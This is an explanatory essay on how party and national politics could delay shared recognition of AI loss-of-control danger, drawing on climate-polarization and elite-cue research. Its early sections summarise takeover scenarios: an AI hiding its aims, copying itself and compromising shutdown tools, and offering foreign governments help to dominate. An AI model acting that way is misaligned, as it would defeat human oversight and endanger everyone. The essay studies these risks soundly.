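# Partisan and national politicization as a barrier to shared recognition of AI danger

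## Why a shared judgment of AI danger might be needed, and how politics could prevent it

A question is politicized when it becomes a conflict between parties, ideological camps or states. This is a normal part of public life, and on most questions the harm is tolerable because the losing side can try again at the next election. Some writers on artificial intelligence worry that the next election could be too late if an AI system gains power that people cannot take back while the parties and states that could have stopped it are still arguing over whether it is dangerous. Stopping it might require shared recognition, meaning that the actors who would have to cooperate agree that an AI system, or a line of AI development, is dangerous enough to act against. The usual comparison is climate change, on which Americans' judgments split along party lines.

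### Loss of control and decisive strategic advantage

Loss of control means an AI system acting against human wishes in ways people cannot correct, but official wordings differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared existing definitions and found no common, clear one. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the loosest usage includes a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails, while the strictest covers only harm that is both maximal and permanent. Two politicians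 could therefore agree on everything that has happened and still dispute whether control has been lost.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, he defined it as the holder having advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the holder might be able to keep such a lead indefinitely. The holder could be a state that builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before its rivals do, or it could be the AI itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a government racing for world dominance may build systems whose goals differ from its own, and that these systems may seize power.

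AI-enabled domination and loss of control overlap, but either can happen without the other. A state could dominate the world with an AI that obeys it perfectly, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without a machine taking charge. The difference affects who might resist. Everyone has reason to fear a system that no one can correct, but a government about to dominate its rivals will not join a coalition to prevent it from doing so.

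Neither has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* found growing evidence of abilities that undermine control, and some use of them in certain scenarios, but still judged them insufficient for actual loss of control.

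### How the stronger side could lose

An AI system gaining power would at first face opponents with far more resources, including armies, money, factories and the power stations that supply its own data centres. People and states acting together ought to win. But they could lose if they recognized the danger too late, or if they recognized it separately and so failed to act together.

The more familiar worry is that people might recognize the danger too late. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that people could not contain a superintelligence determined to thwart them, and could stop it only before it reached that level. A system with its own aims would have strong reason to hide them until then, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree on whether anyone would notice in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse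 (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that by the time people discover the deception, the system may have made many copies of itself and compromised the tools designed to shut it down. There may also be no single moment when control is lost. *Signals in the Noise* describes an account in which people lose control through drift and dependency, as they gradually stop taking part in the systems that govern their lives.

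AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose the ability to change the outcome. This may come years before any visible takeover. In one of his three examples, other developers are about to build a dangerous system and there is no time left to convince them of the risk. In another, AI has become so profitable that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is still weak at most things but very good at persuasion, and public life has become so "politicized and tribal" that governments will not take the risk seriously. In all three, the obstacle is failing to persuade other people, and none requires an AI that could defeat humans by force.

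Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) gives historical examples of the harm that can come from acting separately. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against an empire of several million. When he made his final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had roughly 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and took the whole region. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war.

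The analogy has limits. Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. He also credits technology and diplomatic skill, and notes that the conquistadors fought one another throughout, so division alone cannot explain who lost. Still, Cortés's allies had noticed him, but found him useful against an older enemy they wanted to defeat. A government that fears its rival more than it fears AI could reason the same way, and an AI system could exploit that. Rendall and colleagues quote the writer Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI sending copies of its code to foreign governments that have little to lose and offering to help them dominate the world.

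### The argument from politicization

Politics enters as one possible reason why recognition would come late or piecemeal. The argument runs as follows.

1. Stopping a dangerous AI system, or the development that leads to it, takes several actors, such as rival parties in a legislature or rival states with advanced AI.
2. Those actors will act together only on a common judgment that the danger is serious enough.
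3. Judgments about new risks often undergo identity coding: a belief about the risk comes to signal which group a person belongs to.
4. Once that has happened, new evidence no longer brings the groups closer together.
5. Agreement therefore comes after the point of no return, or never.

Step 1 is true only where no single actor can remove the danger. If a dangerous system runs in one company's data centre and the company can switch it off, the opinions of two parties and two superpowers hardly matter. The step is much stronger when the task is to keep anyone from building such a system. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also invoke the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious member of a group to decide the outcome for everyone.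 The more actors whose consent is needed, the less likely it is that all of them will agree.

Step 2 is probably too strong, because coalitions often form among people with different reasons. A party worried about jobs and a party worried about children's safety might both vote for limits on AI that also happen to reduce the risk of losing control, though limits chosen for other reasons could easily miss the dangerous systems. Even a shared judgment would not always be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to pause or race. Under some conditions, mainly when the two are nearly level, both can accept that a race will probably end in ruin and race anyway, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than the catastrophe. So a shared judgment makes joint action more likely, but it doesn't guarantee joint action and isn't always required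 for it.

The word "often" in step 3 matters because some risks never become markers of party identity. For the argument to apply to AI, people would have to come to expect belief in the danger, or disbelief, from one side. That expectation is separate from the belief itself, as an experiment with chatbots illustrates. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had partisans discuss politics with an AI, which in some conversations broke their expectations, for instance by taking the other party's identity and then agreeing with them. Participants' own positions did not become more moderate or more extreme, but they became less hostile to the other party and perceived less distance between the two sides' opinions. The paper attributes these changes to a weaker "perceived correspondence between partisan identity and political judgment", which is close to what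 identity coding means. The experiment concerned political opinion in general, so the result is little evidence of how readily AI danger would become coded in this way.

Step 4 makes the argument's boldest claim, that politically coded beliefs resist evidence. The argument would still hold if evidence merely changed minds more slowly in a divided public than in an undivided one, provided the delay lasted longer than the time available.

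Step 5 therefore depends on how much time there is. With ten years of clear warnings, even slow and reluctant convergence might be enough. If the warning came only a week ahead, or the system hid itself completely, a public without party divisions would fail too. Politicization makes the difference when evidence arrives early enough to be useful but is ambiguous enough to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to expect such evidence. It finds it hard to say at what threshold a system would be likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory measures. Even with agreed thresholds, abilities may interact in ways that make it difficult to tell when a system has crossed them. A party that wanted to doubt a warning would therefore have legitimate grounds for doing so.

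A rival explanation for late recognition involves no partisanship. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence and experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, a view that leaders of every party could share.

### Measuring division

Partisan polarization means that supporters of different parties hold views that are far apart or moving apart. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the answers of two parties' supporters to the same poll question. Both terms describe how far apart the parties are, not how worried people are.

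Suppose a country has two parties, the Reds and the Greens, and a pollster asks whether people worry that AI could escape human control. In the first year 50% of Reds and 45% of Greens say yes. Two years later the figures are 85% and 60%.

| Invented poll: "worried" | Reds | Greens | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Third year | 85% | 60% | 25 points |

Worry about AI has risen in both parties, and most supporters of each now share it, but the gap between the parties has also grown fivefold. A newspaper could accurately report either that the country is united in alarm or that AI is dividing it. If only 10% of each party were worried, there would be no gap, but there would be no shared recognition of danger either. Whether people would act in time depends at least as much on the level of concern in the less worried party as on the gap between the two.

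A polling gap between the parties' voters is also weak evidence of politicization. The Reds might be older, or work in jobs more exposed to AI. And an issue can be politicized without such a gap, because politicians can fight bitterly over a subject on which their voters barely differ.

### Four judgments that polls often merge

"Worried about AI" can refer to at least four separate judgments, about whether the danger is real, how urgent it is, what should be done about it, and who can be trusted to do it. People can agree that the danger is real and disagree about the other three, and a poll that asked only whether it was real would miss their disagreement. For example, two legislators might both believe that a future AI system could escape human control. One expects this within three years, wants a federal agency to license the largest systems, and trusts the agency's scientists over the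 companies. Her colleague thinks it is decades away, believes the best protection is for his own country to stay ahead, and regards the agency as a tool of the other party.

People in real disputes also agree on some premises and disagree on others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme on science and technology. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will concentrate in a few hands, whether the labour market will correct itself without policy, and whether a transition that is good on average justifies intervention. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable and on the present state of the technology, but they disagree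 about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

In the corpus studied by Koçak and colleagues, expert guests on a technology programme argued as individuals, and opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk, they disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. This is mildly encouraging for shared recognition, because events can settle a forecast in a way they cannot settle a clash of values. But events help only if they come before the point of no return, and one of the disputed forecasts is whether there will be a second chance. The disagreement was also sharp without any political party organizing it: 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on existential risk directly contradicted each other, compared with 37% on employment.

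### Party, ideological and national lines

People could divide over AI danger along any of three lines, and each division would obstruct a different kind of action. One is between the supporters and officials of rival parties within a country. This division matters most where a law needs votes from both sides, or where the next government can undo what the current one has done.

Ideological differences divide parties internally. A free-market conservative and a religious conservative may vote for the same candidates but want opposite things from technology companies, and a left-wing party can contain both union members who fear automation and professionals who welcome it. Koçak and colleagues describe the public debate as a quarrel among techno-optimists, "doomers" who fear extinction, and advocates of responsible development who regard talk of extinction as a distraction from nearer harms.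 Because each party contains all three camps, polls can show only a small gap between parties. These internal divisions make cross-party alliances easier to build, but make it harder for a party's leaders to deliver their own members' votes.

Agreement between parties within a country does not remove divisions between countries. Both American parties could come to regard advanced AI as dangerous and conclude that the real danger was China getting it first. Rendall and colleagues argue that an unnecessary race could start this way. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but it may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. The two countries best placed to stop a dangerous system would then have no shared recognition of the danger, even though the American parties agreed with each other.

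## How party leaders turn a new risk into a party issue

Most people cannot check whether the climate is warming dangerously or whether an AI system could escape human control. They depend on what others tell them, and many listen first to the leaders of the party they support. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, a party or a prominent ally that shows supporters which position their side takes. When the leaders of both parties give the same cue about a new risk, their supporters have little reason to divide over it, but when the leaders disagree, supporters can move far apart within a decade, as Americans did over climate change.

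### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of this process in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of university lecture slides, quotes its four assumptions. People who follow an issue closely receive more of the messages about it. People resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Things they have thought about recently come to mind most easily. They answer poll questions by averaging whatever comes to mind. A poll answer therefore reflects the mix of messages a person has received and accepted, with extra weight on the recent ones.

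The sender matters because of the second assumption. A voter who knows nothing about how engineers train AI systems can still discount a warning because she knows it came from a senator of the other party. Her neighbour, who half-heard the same warning on the radio and missed the senator's name, is more likely to accept it.

Suppose the leaders of the Reds, one of the two invented parties from the earlier poll, warn that AI could escape human control. Attentive partisans hear the warning with probability 0.9, and inattentive partisans with probability 0.3. Among those who hear it, Reds accept it with probability 0.8, whether or not they are attentive. Attentive Greens accept it with probability 0.2, and inattentive Greens with probability 0.5, because many of them do not notice who is speaking. The probability that a partisan both hears and accepts the warning is the probability of hearing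 it multiplied by the probability of accepting it once heard.

| Invented example | Reds: hear × accept | Greens: hear × accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Inattentive | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.09 |

Attentive people divide along party lines six times as much as inattentive people, because two effects multiply. Attentive people hear the warning three times as often, and once they have heard it, the sender's party makes twice as much difference to them (a gap of 0.6, from 0.8 against 0.2, compared with a gap of 0.3, from 0.8 against 0.5).

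If the Green leaders then reply that the fear is exaggerated, attentive people in both parties are four times as likely to absorb their own leaders' message as the other side's. For inattentive people, the ratio is only 1.6 to 1. Zaller, in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, applied a version of the model, with two opposing streams of messages, to American opinion on the Vietnam War.

If the Green leaders repeat the warning instead, attentive Greens hear it from people they trust and accept it as readily as attentive Reds do. There is no party gap, and the people who follow politics most closely are the most convinced of the danger. Attention to politics can therefore unite people or divide them, depending on what the leaders say, and researchers can test this prediction.

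Zaller later thought he had made leaders too powerful. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he stands by the core of the model but argues that politicians choose many of their cues by guessing what voters will want, so voters have some influence on leaders. His example is John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time did not show that they felt so strongly. Zaller also lists racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes as attitudes that leaders often chose not to challenge even when they would have liked to.

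He also questions how much opinions learned from leaders matter to voters. He cites research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. If a party's supporters tell pollsters that the danger of AI is exaggerated, and do so mainly because their leaders have said it, a leader who changed position might lose few of their votes.

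Zaller's strongest evidence for cue-taking is a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 89% of those who wanted to stay in Iraq did not favour government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to pull out. The two issues have no obvious connection, and Zaller takes the pattern as a sign that people were adopting sets of positions from their leaders. He concedes that a survey taken at one moment cannot prove this, since well-informed people might have reached the same set of positions by reasoning from their own values.

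### How Americans divided over climate change

Climate change offers better evidence because pollsters asked the same questions for decades while party leaders changed their positions. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) traces the political history. The issue reached the national agenda in the late 1980s, and by the early 1990s scientists, environmental groups and sympathetic officials had established it as a legitimate problem. Conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians organized against it around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, which they saw as a threat to free markets. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders attacked mainstream climate science and promoted a few dissenting scientists.

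The dispute over climate change intensified again before the Kyoto climate conference of December 1997, then subsided. It was barely an issue in the 2000 presidential election, although Al Gore called for urgent action and George W. Bush questioned the science, as his administration continued to do. Gore became the best-known advocate of action, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. By 2010, Republican candidates were expected to be sceptical about climate change.

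Voters divided after their leaders did. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were 70% and 29%. McCright and Dunlap found that the gap still widened after they controlled for other differences between the parties' supporters, including age, income, race, religious observance and sympathy for the environmental movement.

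Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports the newest figures, from a March 2026 poll. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 adults, with a margin of error of four points (UPI, 2026). The margin is wider for each party's supporters.

| Gallup question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects have already begun | 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
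| | 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |

In 2001 a narrow majority of Republicans accepted that humans were causing global warming. The gap between the parties on whether warming had begun then grew in two stages. Until 2010 the share of Republicans who said it had begun fell by 20 points, while the share of Democrats rose by about 9. Since then the Republican share has hardly changed, and almost all of the further widening has come from Democrats. This comparison is approximate because McCright and Dunlap calculated the earlier figures and Gallup the later ones. The growing gap after 2010 is therefore poor evidence that Republicans kept becoming more sceptical about whether warming had begun.

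In March 2026, 6% of Republicans told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about climate change, the lowest share it has recorded for them. Among all Americans the share was 44%, close to the record high. Someone who saw only the national figure would miss how few Republicans were worried.

The model's main prediction also holds up well. Over the decade to 2010, the party gap on whether warming had begun was 19 points among people without a college degree and 34 points among graduates. It was 18 points among people who claimed less than a very good understanding of the issue and 42 points among those who said they understood it very well. Democrats who claimed to understand it very well were more likely than other Democrats to say that warming had begun, but Republicans who claimed the same were less likely than other Republicans to say so. Understanding was self-reported, and some people may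 have claimed it because they already held a firm opinion. Even so, the pattern counts against the expectation that education alone will close the gap. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and likewise found that people divided by party only as they acquired information and learned where their leaders stood.

Some Republicans apparently heard that most scientists believed global warming was occurring but did not believe it themselves. When Gallup (2008) asked whether most scientists held this belief, the share of Republicans saying yes rose from 39% in 1997 to 56% in 2001 and was still 56% in 2008. Between 2001 and 2008, the share of Republicans who thought that warming had begun fell from 49% to 42%. Gallup advised caution because it had asked the question only a few times, but the result suggests that publicizing a scientific consensus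 and persuading people of it are separate tasks. If AI researchers ever reached a consensus about the danger, they might have to do both.

### Which leaders changed people's minds

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic politicians had much to do with Republicans becoming sceptical about climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into two measures of climate scepticism, one quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and one yearly from 1986. They then used software to track the statements that news media attributed to party figures. Cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. Republican scepticism tended to rise when Democrats were prominent in the news supporting climate science.

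In the worked example of Zaller's model, a Green who rejects a Red warning keeps the opinion she already had. Merkley and Stecula go further and describe a backlash, in which hearing the other side endorse a claim makes people believe it less than before. If they are right, a politician who takes up AI danger as a personal cause could make the other party's voters less worried than if he had kept quiet.

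The timing supports Merkley and Stecula's reading. According to Big Think's summary of the study, the cues came before the changes in opinion, and changes in opinion did not predict later cues. This partly answers Zaller's worry that leaders merely follow their voters, but it does not rule out a third cause. Democrats probably talk most about the climate when they are proposing regulation, and Republicans may have been reacting to the proposal rather than to the speaker. To test cause and effect directly, Merkley and Stecula showed about 3,000 people a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat, and the cues raised scepticism among some of them. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they were not a representative sample of Americans.

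Party leaders create some doubts about science, but not all of them. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who took in more political news were much more likely to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. A general distrust of science cannot explain this difference, since the same people were watching the same news. Conservatives had evidently learned their doubts about climate change from politics and their doubts about evolution elsewhere.

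Three further findings by Tesler fit the idea that the leaders' disagreement came first. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan matter, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The model predicts roughly this pattern when attentive people have no partisan reason to reject a message. Among the countries he compared, the United States was the only one where interest in politics predicted both disbelief among conservatives and belief among liberals. Finally, a national survey experiment suggested that Americans would be less sceptical of man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would have no similar effect.

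Tesler's survey experiment and Merkley and Stecula's results both suggest that the warning should come from leaders whom the doubters trust. But outside a survey, when politicians break with their party, rivals will answer them, and their supporters may decide that they have changed sides.

### The part played by industry

Many people attribute American climate scepticism mainly to fossil-fuel companies. McCright and Dunlap describe how the industry, its business allies and conservative think tanks worked to discredit climate science, with oil and coal companies paying for some of the think tanks' work. American reporters who thought objectivity meant presenting two sides unintentionally helped them by giving a handful of dissenting scientists far more prominence than their standing in the field justified. Research that McCright and Dunlap cite found that American newspapers were more likely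 than those in other developed countries to portray climate science as uncertain.

Merkley and Stecula doubt that this campaign had much direct effect on the public. In *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?*, a debate published by the Breakthrough Institute, they argue that there is little evidence the misinformation reached ordinary people on a scale that mattered. The timing partly supports their view. McCright and Dunlap report that after 1997 many fossil-fuel companies, with the glaring exception of ExxonMobil, stopped attacking the science and began advertising their environmental credentials. Most of the division among voters came later. The party gap in worrying "a great deal" about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 points in 2017, according to a Breakthrough Institute essay citing Gallup.

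The disagreement is partly about how industry influence reaches the public. A company that can persuade a party does not need to persuade voters directly. In Zaller's revised account of politics, a central role belongs to interest groups and activists, who help choose a party's candidates to get politicians committed to their causes. On that view, industry-funded think tanks could have supplied Republican politicians with arguments in the 1990s, and voters could have learned the position from those politicians years later. This would fit both the industry's documented efforts and the weak evidence that it influenced the public directly, but none of these studies traces the whole chain from company to voter.

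Work by Jan Magnus, an econometrician in Amsterdam, challenges the emphasis on politicians and news. He finds that social pressure shapes American climate opinion much more than the media do. In his model, even if Republicans controlled all the media and broadcast only right-wing news, climate opinion in Democratic counties would not weaken. Social pressure may still be the last stage of leaders' influence, if people pass leaders' cues on to one another. But that would make a belief tied to a party harder to undo, because a leader who changed his mind would also have to change the minds of people's neighbours.

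### Experiments with a leader's name

Unlike history, experiments can show what voters would have thought if their leader had taken the other side, provided researchers find a leader who might plausibly do so. In a 2019 study, the political scientists Barber and Pope told some respondents that Donald Trump backed liberal policies and others that he backed conservative ones. The supplement to a later study, *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?*, reports a repeat of the experiment on a new sample with twenty issues, from the minimum wage to gun sales. For each issue, respondents were randomly assigned to see the policy alone, with Trump on the liberal side, or with Trump on the conservative side.

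Republicans followed Trump whether he took the liberal or the conservative side. The researchers scored opinion as the share taking the liberal side minus the share taking the conservative side. Among Republicans, a liberal cue from Trump raised that score by 24 points and a conservative cue lowered it by 15. A 24-point shift would result if 12 in every 100 Republicans switched from the conservative side to the liberal side. That is a large effect for one added sentence, but it also means most Republicans gave the answer they would have given anyway.

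Democrats' score moved by two points or less whichever side Trump took. If hearing an opponent endorse a position reliably drove people away from it, Democrats should have supported liberal policies less once they learned that Trump supported them. This result doesn't fit well with the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe. Perhaps a backlash needs years of repetition, or perhaps it happens only when people don't already have a firm view, but a single sentence about the minimum wage can't test either possibility.

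The later study tested whether people follow leaders less on issues they care about. Respondents rated how much each issue mattered to them in a first survey and received the cues in a second. The liberal Trump cue moved people who cared least about an issue by about 16 points and people who cared most by about 6. The researchers found no clear pattern for the conservative cue, so the results only partly confirm the idea. People who cared more about an issue may also have differed in other ways, because researchers cannot randomly assign how much people care.

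Still, it suggests that a party's first statements on a new risk could have unusual influence, because few people care about it yet. Leaders might find their position much harder to reverse once the issue matters to their voters. Climate change loosely fits this pattern, since Republicans were closely divided on the basic facts in 2001 and no longer are.

The twenty issues included climate change but not AI. The climate question asked whether people would "support or oppose acknowledging" that humans are the largest cause, so a respondent could believe the science and still say "oppose" because she disliked what acknowledgement would lead to. A useful experiment on AI danger would keep these judgments apart by attaching a leader's name to separate statements that the danger is real, that it is urgent, and that the government should act in a particular way. A leader might change his supporters'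 views on the remedy a lot but have little effect on whether they believe the danger exists.

People who hear a good argument and learn that their party's leader rejects it could still give some weight to both. The twenty-issue experiment did not test whether they do, because respondents saw a policy and sometimes a leader's cue, but never an argument.

If they do, new evidence could raise worry about AI by the same amount in both parties. The gap between them would be as wide as before, but both might end up alarmed. The climate record is discouraging, since Republicans did not become more alarmed as the evidence accumulated. But they heard counter-arguments as well as cues during those decades, so we can't tell from the record what the cues alone would have done.

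### When leaders gain from a divided public

So far, leaders have divided the public as a by-product of disagreeing with each other. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model, without data, to study when they would do it on purpose. The paper starts from the premise that AI is making persuasion cheap, so politicians may soon be able to choose what the public thinks instead of working around it.

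In the model, a ruling elite chooses between two policies and needs at least half the public to support the one it wants. Which one it wants depends on circumstances, which can change from one period to the next. The elite can shift public support, but the cost rises steeply with the size of the shift, and it will never spend more on a shift than the policy is worth to it.

In an invented example, an elite values its preferred policy at 1, and shifting a share of the public costs 25 times the square of that share. Moving 10% of the public therefore costs 0.25, and moving 20% costs 1. The elite now wants to abandon a policy it once favoured. If 80% of the public still supports the old policy, the elite must move 30% to reach an even split. That costs 2.25, more than the change is worth, so it keeps the old policy. If 60% support the old policy, reversing course costs only 0.25, so the elite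 does it. If the public is already evenly split, reversing course costs nothing.

A leader who might want to change direction benefits from a divided public, because a united one is hard to turn around. Kunievsky proves that a single elite that shifts opinion never moves it further from an even split and generally moves it closer, even though the elite does not value division for its own sake. Opinion moves faster when persuasion is easier.

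An evenly split public is less useful to a leader who has a rival, because the next government can turn it just as easily. In Kunievsky's second version of the model, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. With the same invented costs, if one government built 70% support for its policy, reversing that policy would cost its successor as much as the successor could gain. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". In this version, a leader can have a selfish reason to build broad agreement, and competition between parties may make the public less divided.

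That protection depends on the cost of persuasion staying high. If the cost fell from 25 times the square of the shift to 4 times, a government could justify moving half the public, and only a unanimous public would deter it. In Kunievsky's numerical results, when the cost is very low, two rival elites end up with an evenly split public, much as a single elite does, because neither can protect a majority from the other.

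"Polarization" in this model means distance from unanimity, not a gap between the parties. If half of the Reds and half of the Greens feared AI, the public would count as completely polarized even though opinion was the same in both parties. The model also assumes that only the party in power can shift opinion, whereas real opposition parties campaign all the time. So the model can explain why a leader might not want the public to settle a question, but not why the division should follow party lines. Elite cues could explain that. In a country where two parties are about equally strong, making a question partisan is an obvious way to split opinion nearly in half.

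If the model applies to AI, a government that does not yet know whether it will want to speed up or restrain AI has a reason to leave the public unsettled about the danger. A government that has decided, and expects to lose the next election, has a reason to build a large majority for its position, as long as public opinion is hard enough to change that the majority would outlast the next government.

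## Why people resist evidence of danger that conflicts with their group

Voters who take their first opinion of a risk from party leaders will still see some evidence that contradicts those leaders, but it often fails to persuade them. One explanation is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to judge evidence in a way that keeps one in agreement with one's group. If this is right, warnings about AI could accumulate for years without persuading people whose group had come to doubt them. Two other explanations don't depend on group loyalty. People may doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, or they may want the truth but trust different sources.

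### The price of disagreeing with friends

Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* that a person gains almost nothing from being right about a large risk. Nothing a single voter says or buys will change the course of climate change, but if her friends treat opinions about it as a sign of character, they may think less of her for disagreeing with them. Over time she gets into the habit of finding her own side's arguments convincing and spotting the flaws in the other side's. Kahan and colleagues call this rational for the individual but disastrous for everyone collectively.

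Suppose a voter would pay $5 million to be safe from a dangerous AI system, and her opinion has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether her country restrains it. Holding the right opinion is then worth 50 cents to her, which is less than she would lose if it ended even one friendship. If everyone reasons this way, the country ignores a danger that each citizen would have paid $5 million to avoid.

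But that calculation counts only her own safety. If restraint would save 300 million people and she cares about them, the same tiny chance would save 30 lives on average, which gives her a strong reason to get the answer right. A danger that threatens everyone might therefore make conscientious people more careful. But few people calculate like this, and the feedback they get discourages such care. A voter may never learn that she was wrong about a distant risk, while her friends can tell her the same evening that she has said something foolish.

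She could also say something she doesn't believe. Kahan and colleagues think the habit affects the belief itself, but it is hard to tell from a poll whether people sincerely doubt a danger or are only showing loyalty to their group. The difference could matter in an emergency, because people can probably stop pretending faster than they can change their minds.

Kahan and colleagues expect people to resist evidence about a risk only when a position on that risk has become a sign of group membership. People have to accept far more science than they could ever check, and following their group usually leads them to sound conclusions, because a group that kept misleading its members about their safety would not last.

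### Two scales for people's values

Kahan sorts people in his experiments mainly by their values and only secondarily by party. His team uses the term "cultural cognition" for the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. They measure those values on two scales they adapted from the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas.

The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale measures whether people think status and duties should depend on fixed characteristics such as sex, class and ethnicity. Someone at the hierarchical end might agree that society has become too soft and feminine, while someone at the egalitarian end might agree that society should drastically reduce inequality. The individualism–communitarianism scale measures whether people think individuals should look after themselves without interference or the community should secure everyone's welfare even if that limits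 personal choice.

The scales are independent, so they produce four combinations. Two of these account for most of the conflict over technology. Hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss environmental and technological risks because admitting them would justify restraints on markets and criticism of people in authority. Egalitarian communitarians tend to take the same risks seriously because they already associate commerce with inequality and selfishness. These types resemble American conservatives and liberals but are not the same as Republicans and Democrats.

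### What balanced information did

In the mid-2000s, few Americans knew anything about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) found that 81% of people familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of people who were not. Some researchers inferred that the public would come to approve of nanotechnology as people learned more about it.

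To test this, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,862 adults in December 2006. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about its possible benefits and one about its possible risks. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, where higher scores meant the benefits were greater.

| Average rating (1–4) | Definition only | Balanced information | Difference |
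|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The information left the average almost unchanged and moved the two types in opposite directions. The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, describes the evidence as strong, but it seems weaker than that. A shift of 0.16 on a four-point scale is small, and the 350 people who read the information were split among four types. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-tailed tests, and even so the divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level. Republicans and Democrats moved apart by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount. In a second experiment in the series, reported in a brief for the Project on Emerging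 Nanotechnologies, opposing arguments again divided people when no one's name was attached to them.

The team found a larger effect with the HPV vaccine in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008). HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, and in 2007 American states were debating whether to require schoolgirls to be vaccinated against it. The team asked 1,538 adults how risky they thought such a requirement would be. One group of 254 answered without reading anything, and another of 252 first read one argument for vaccination and one against.

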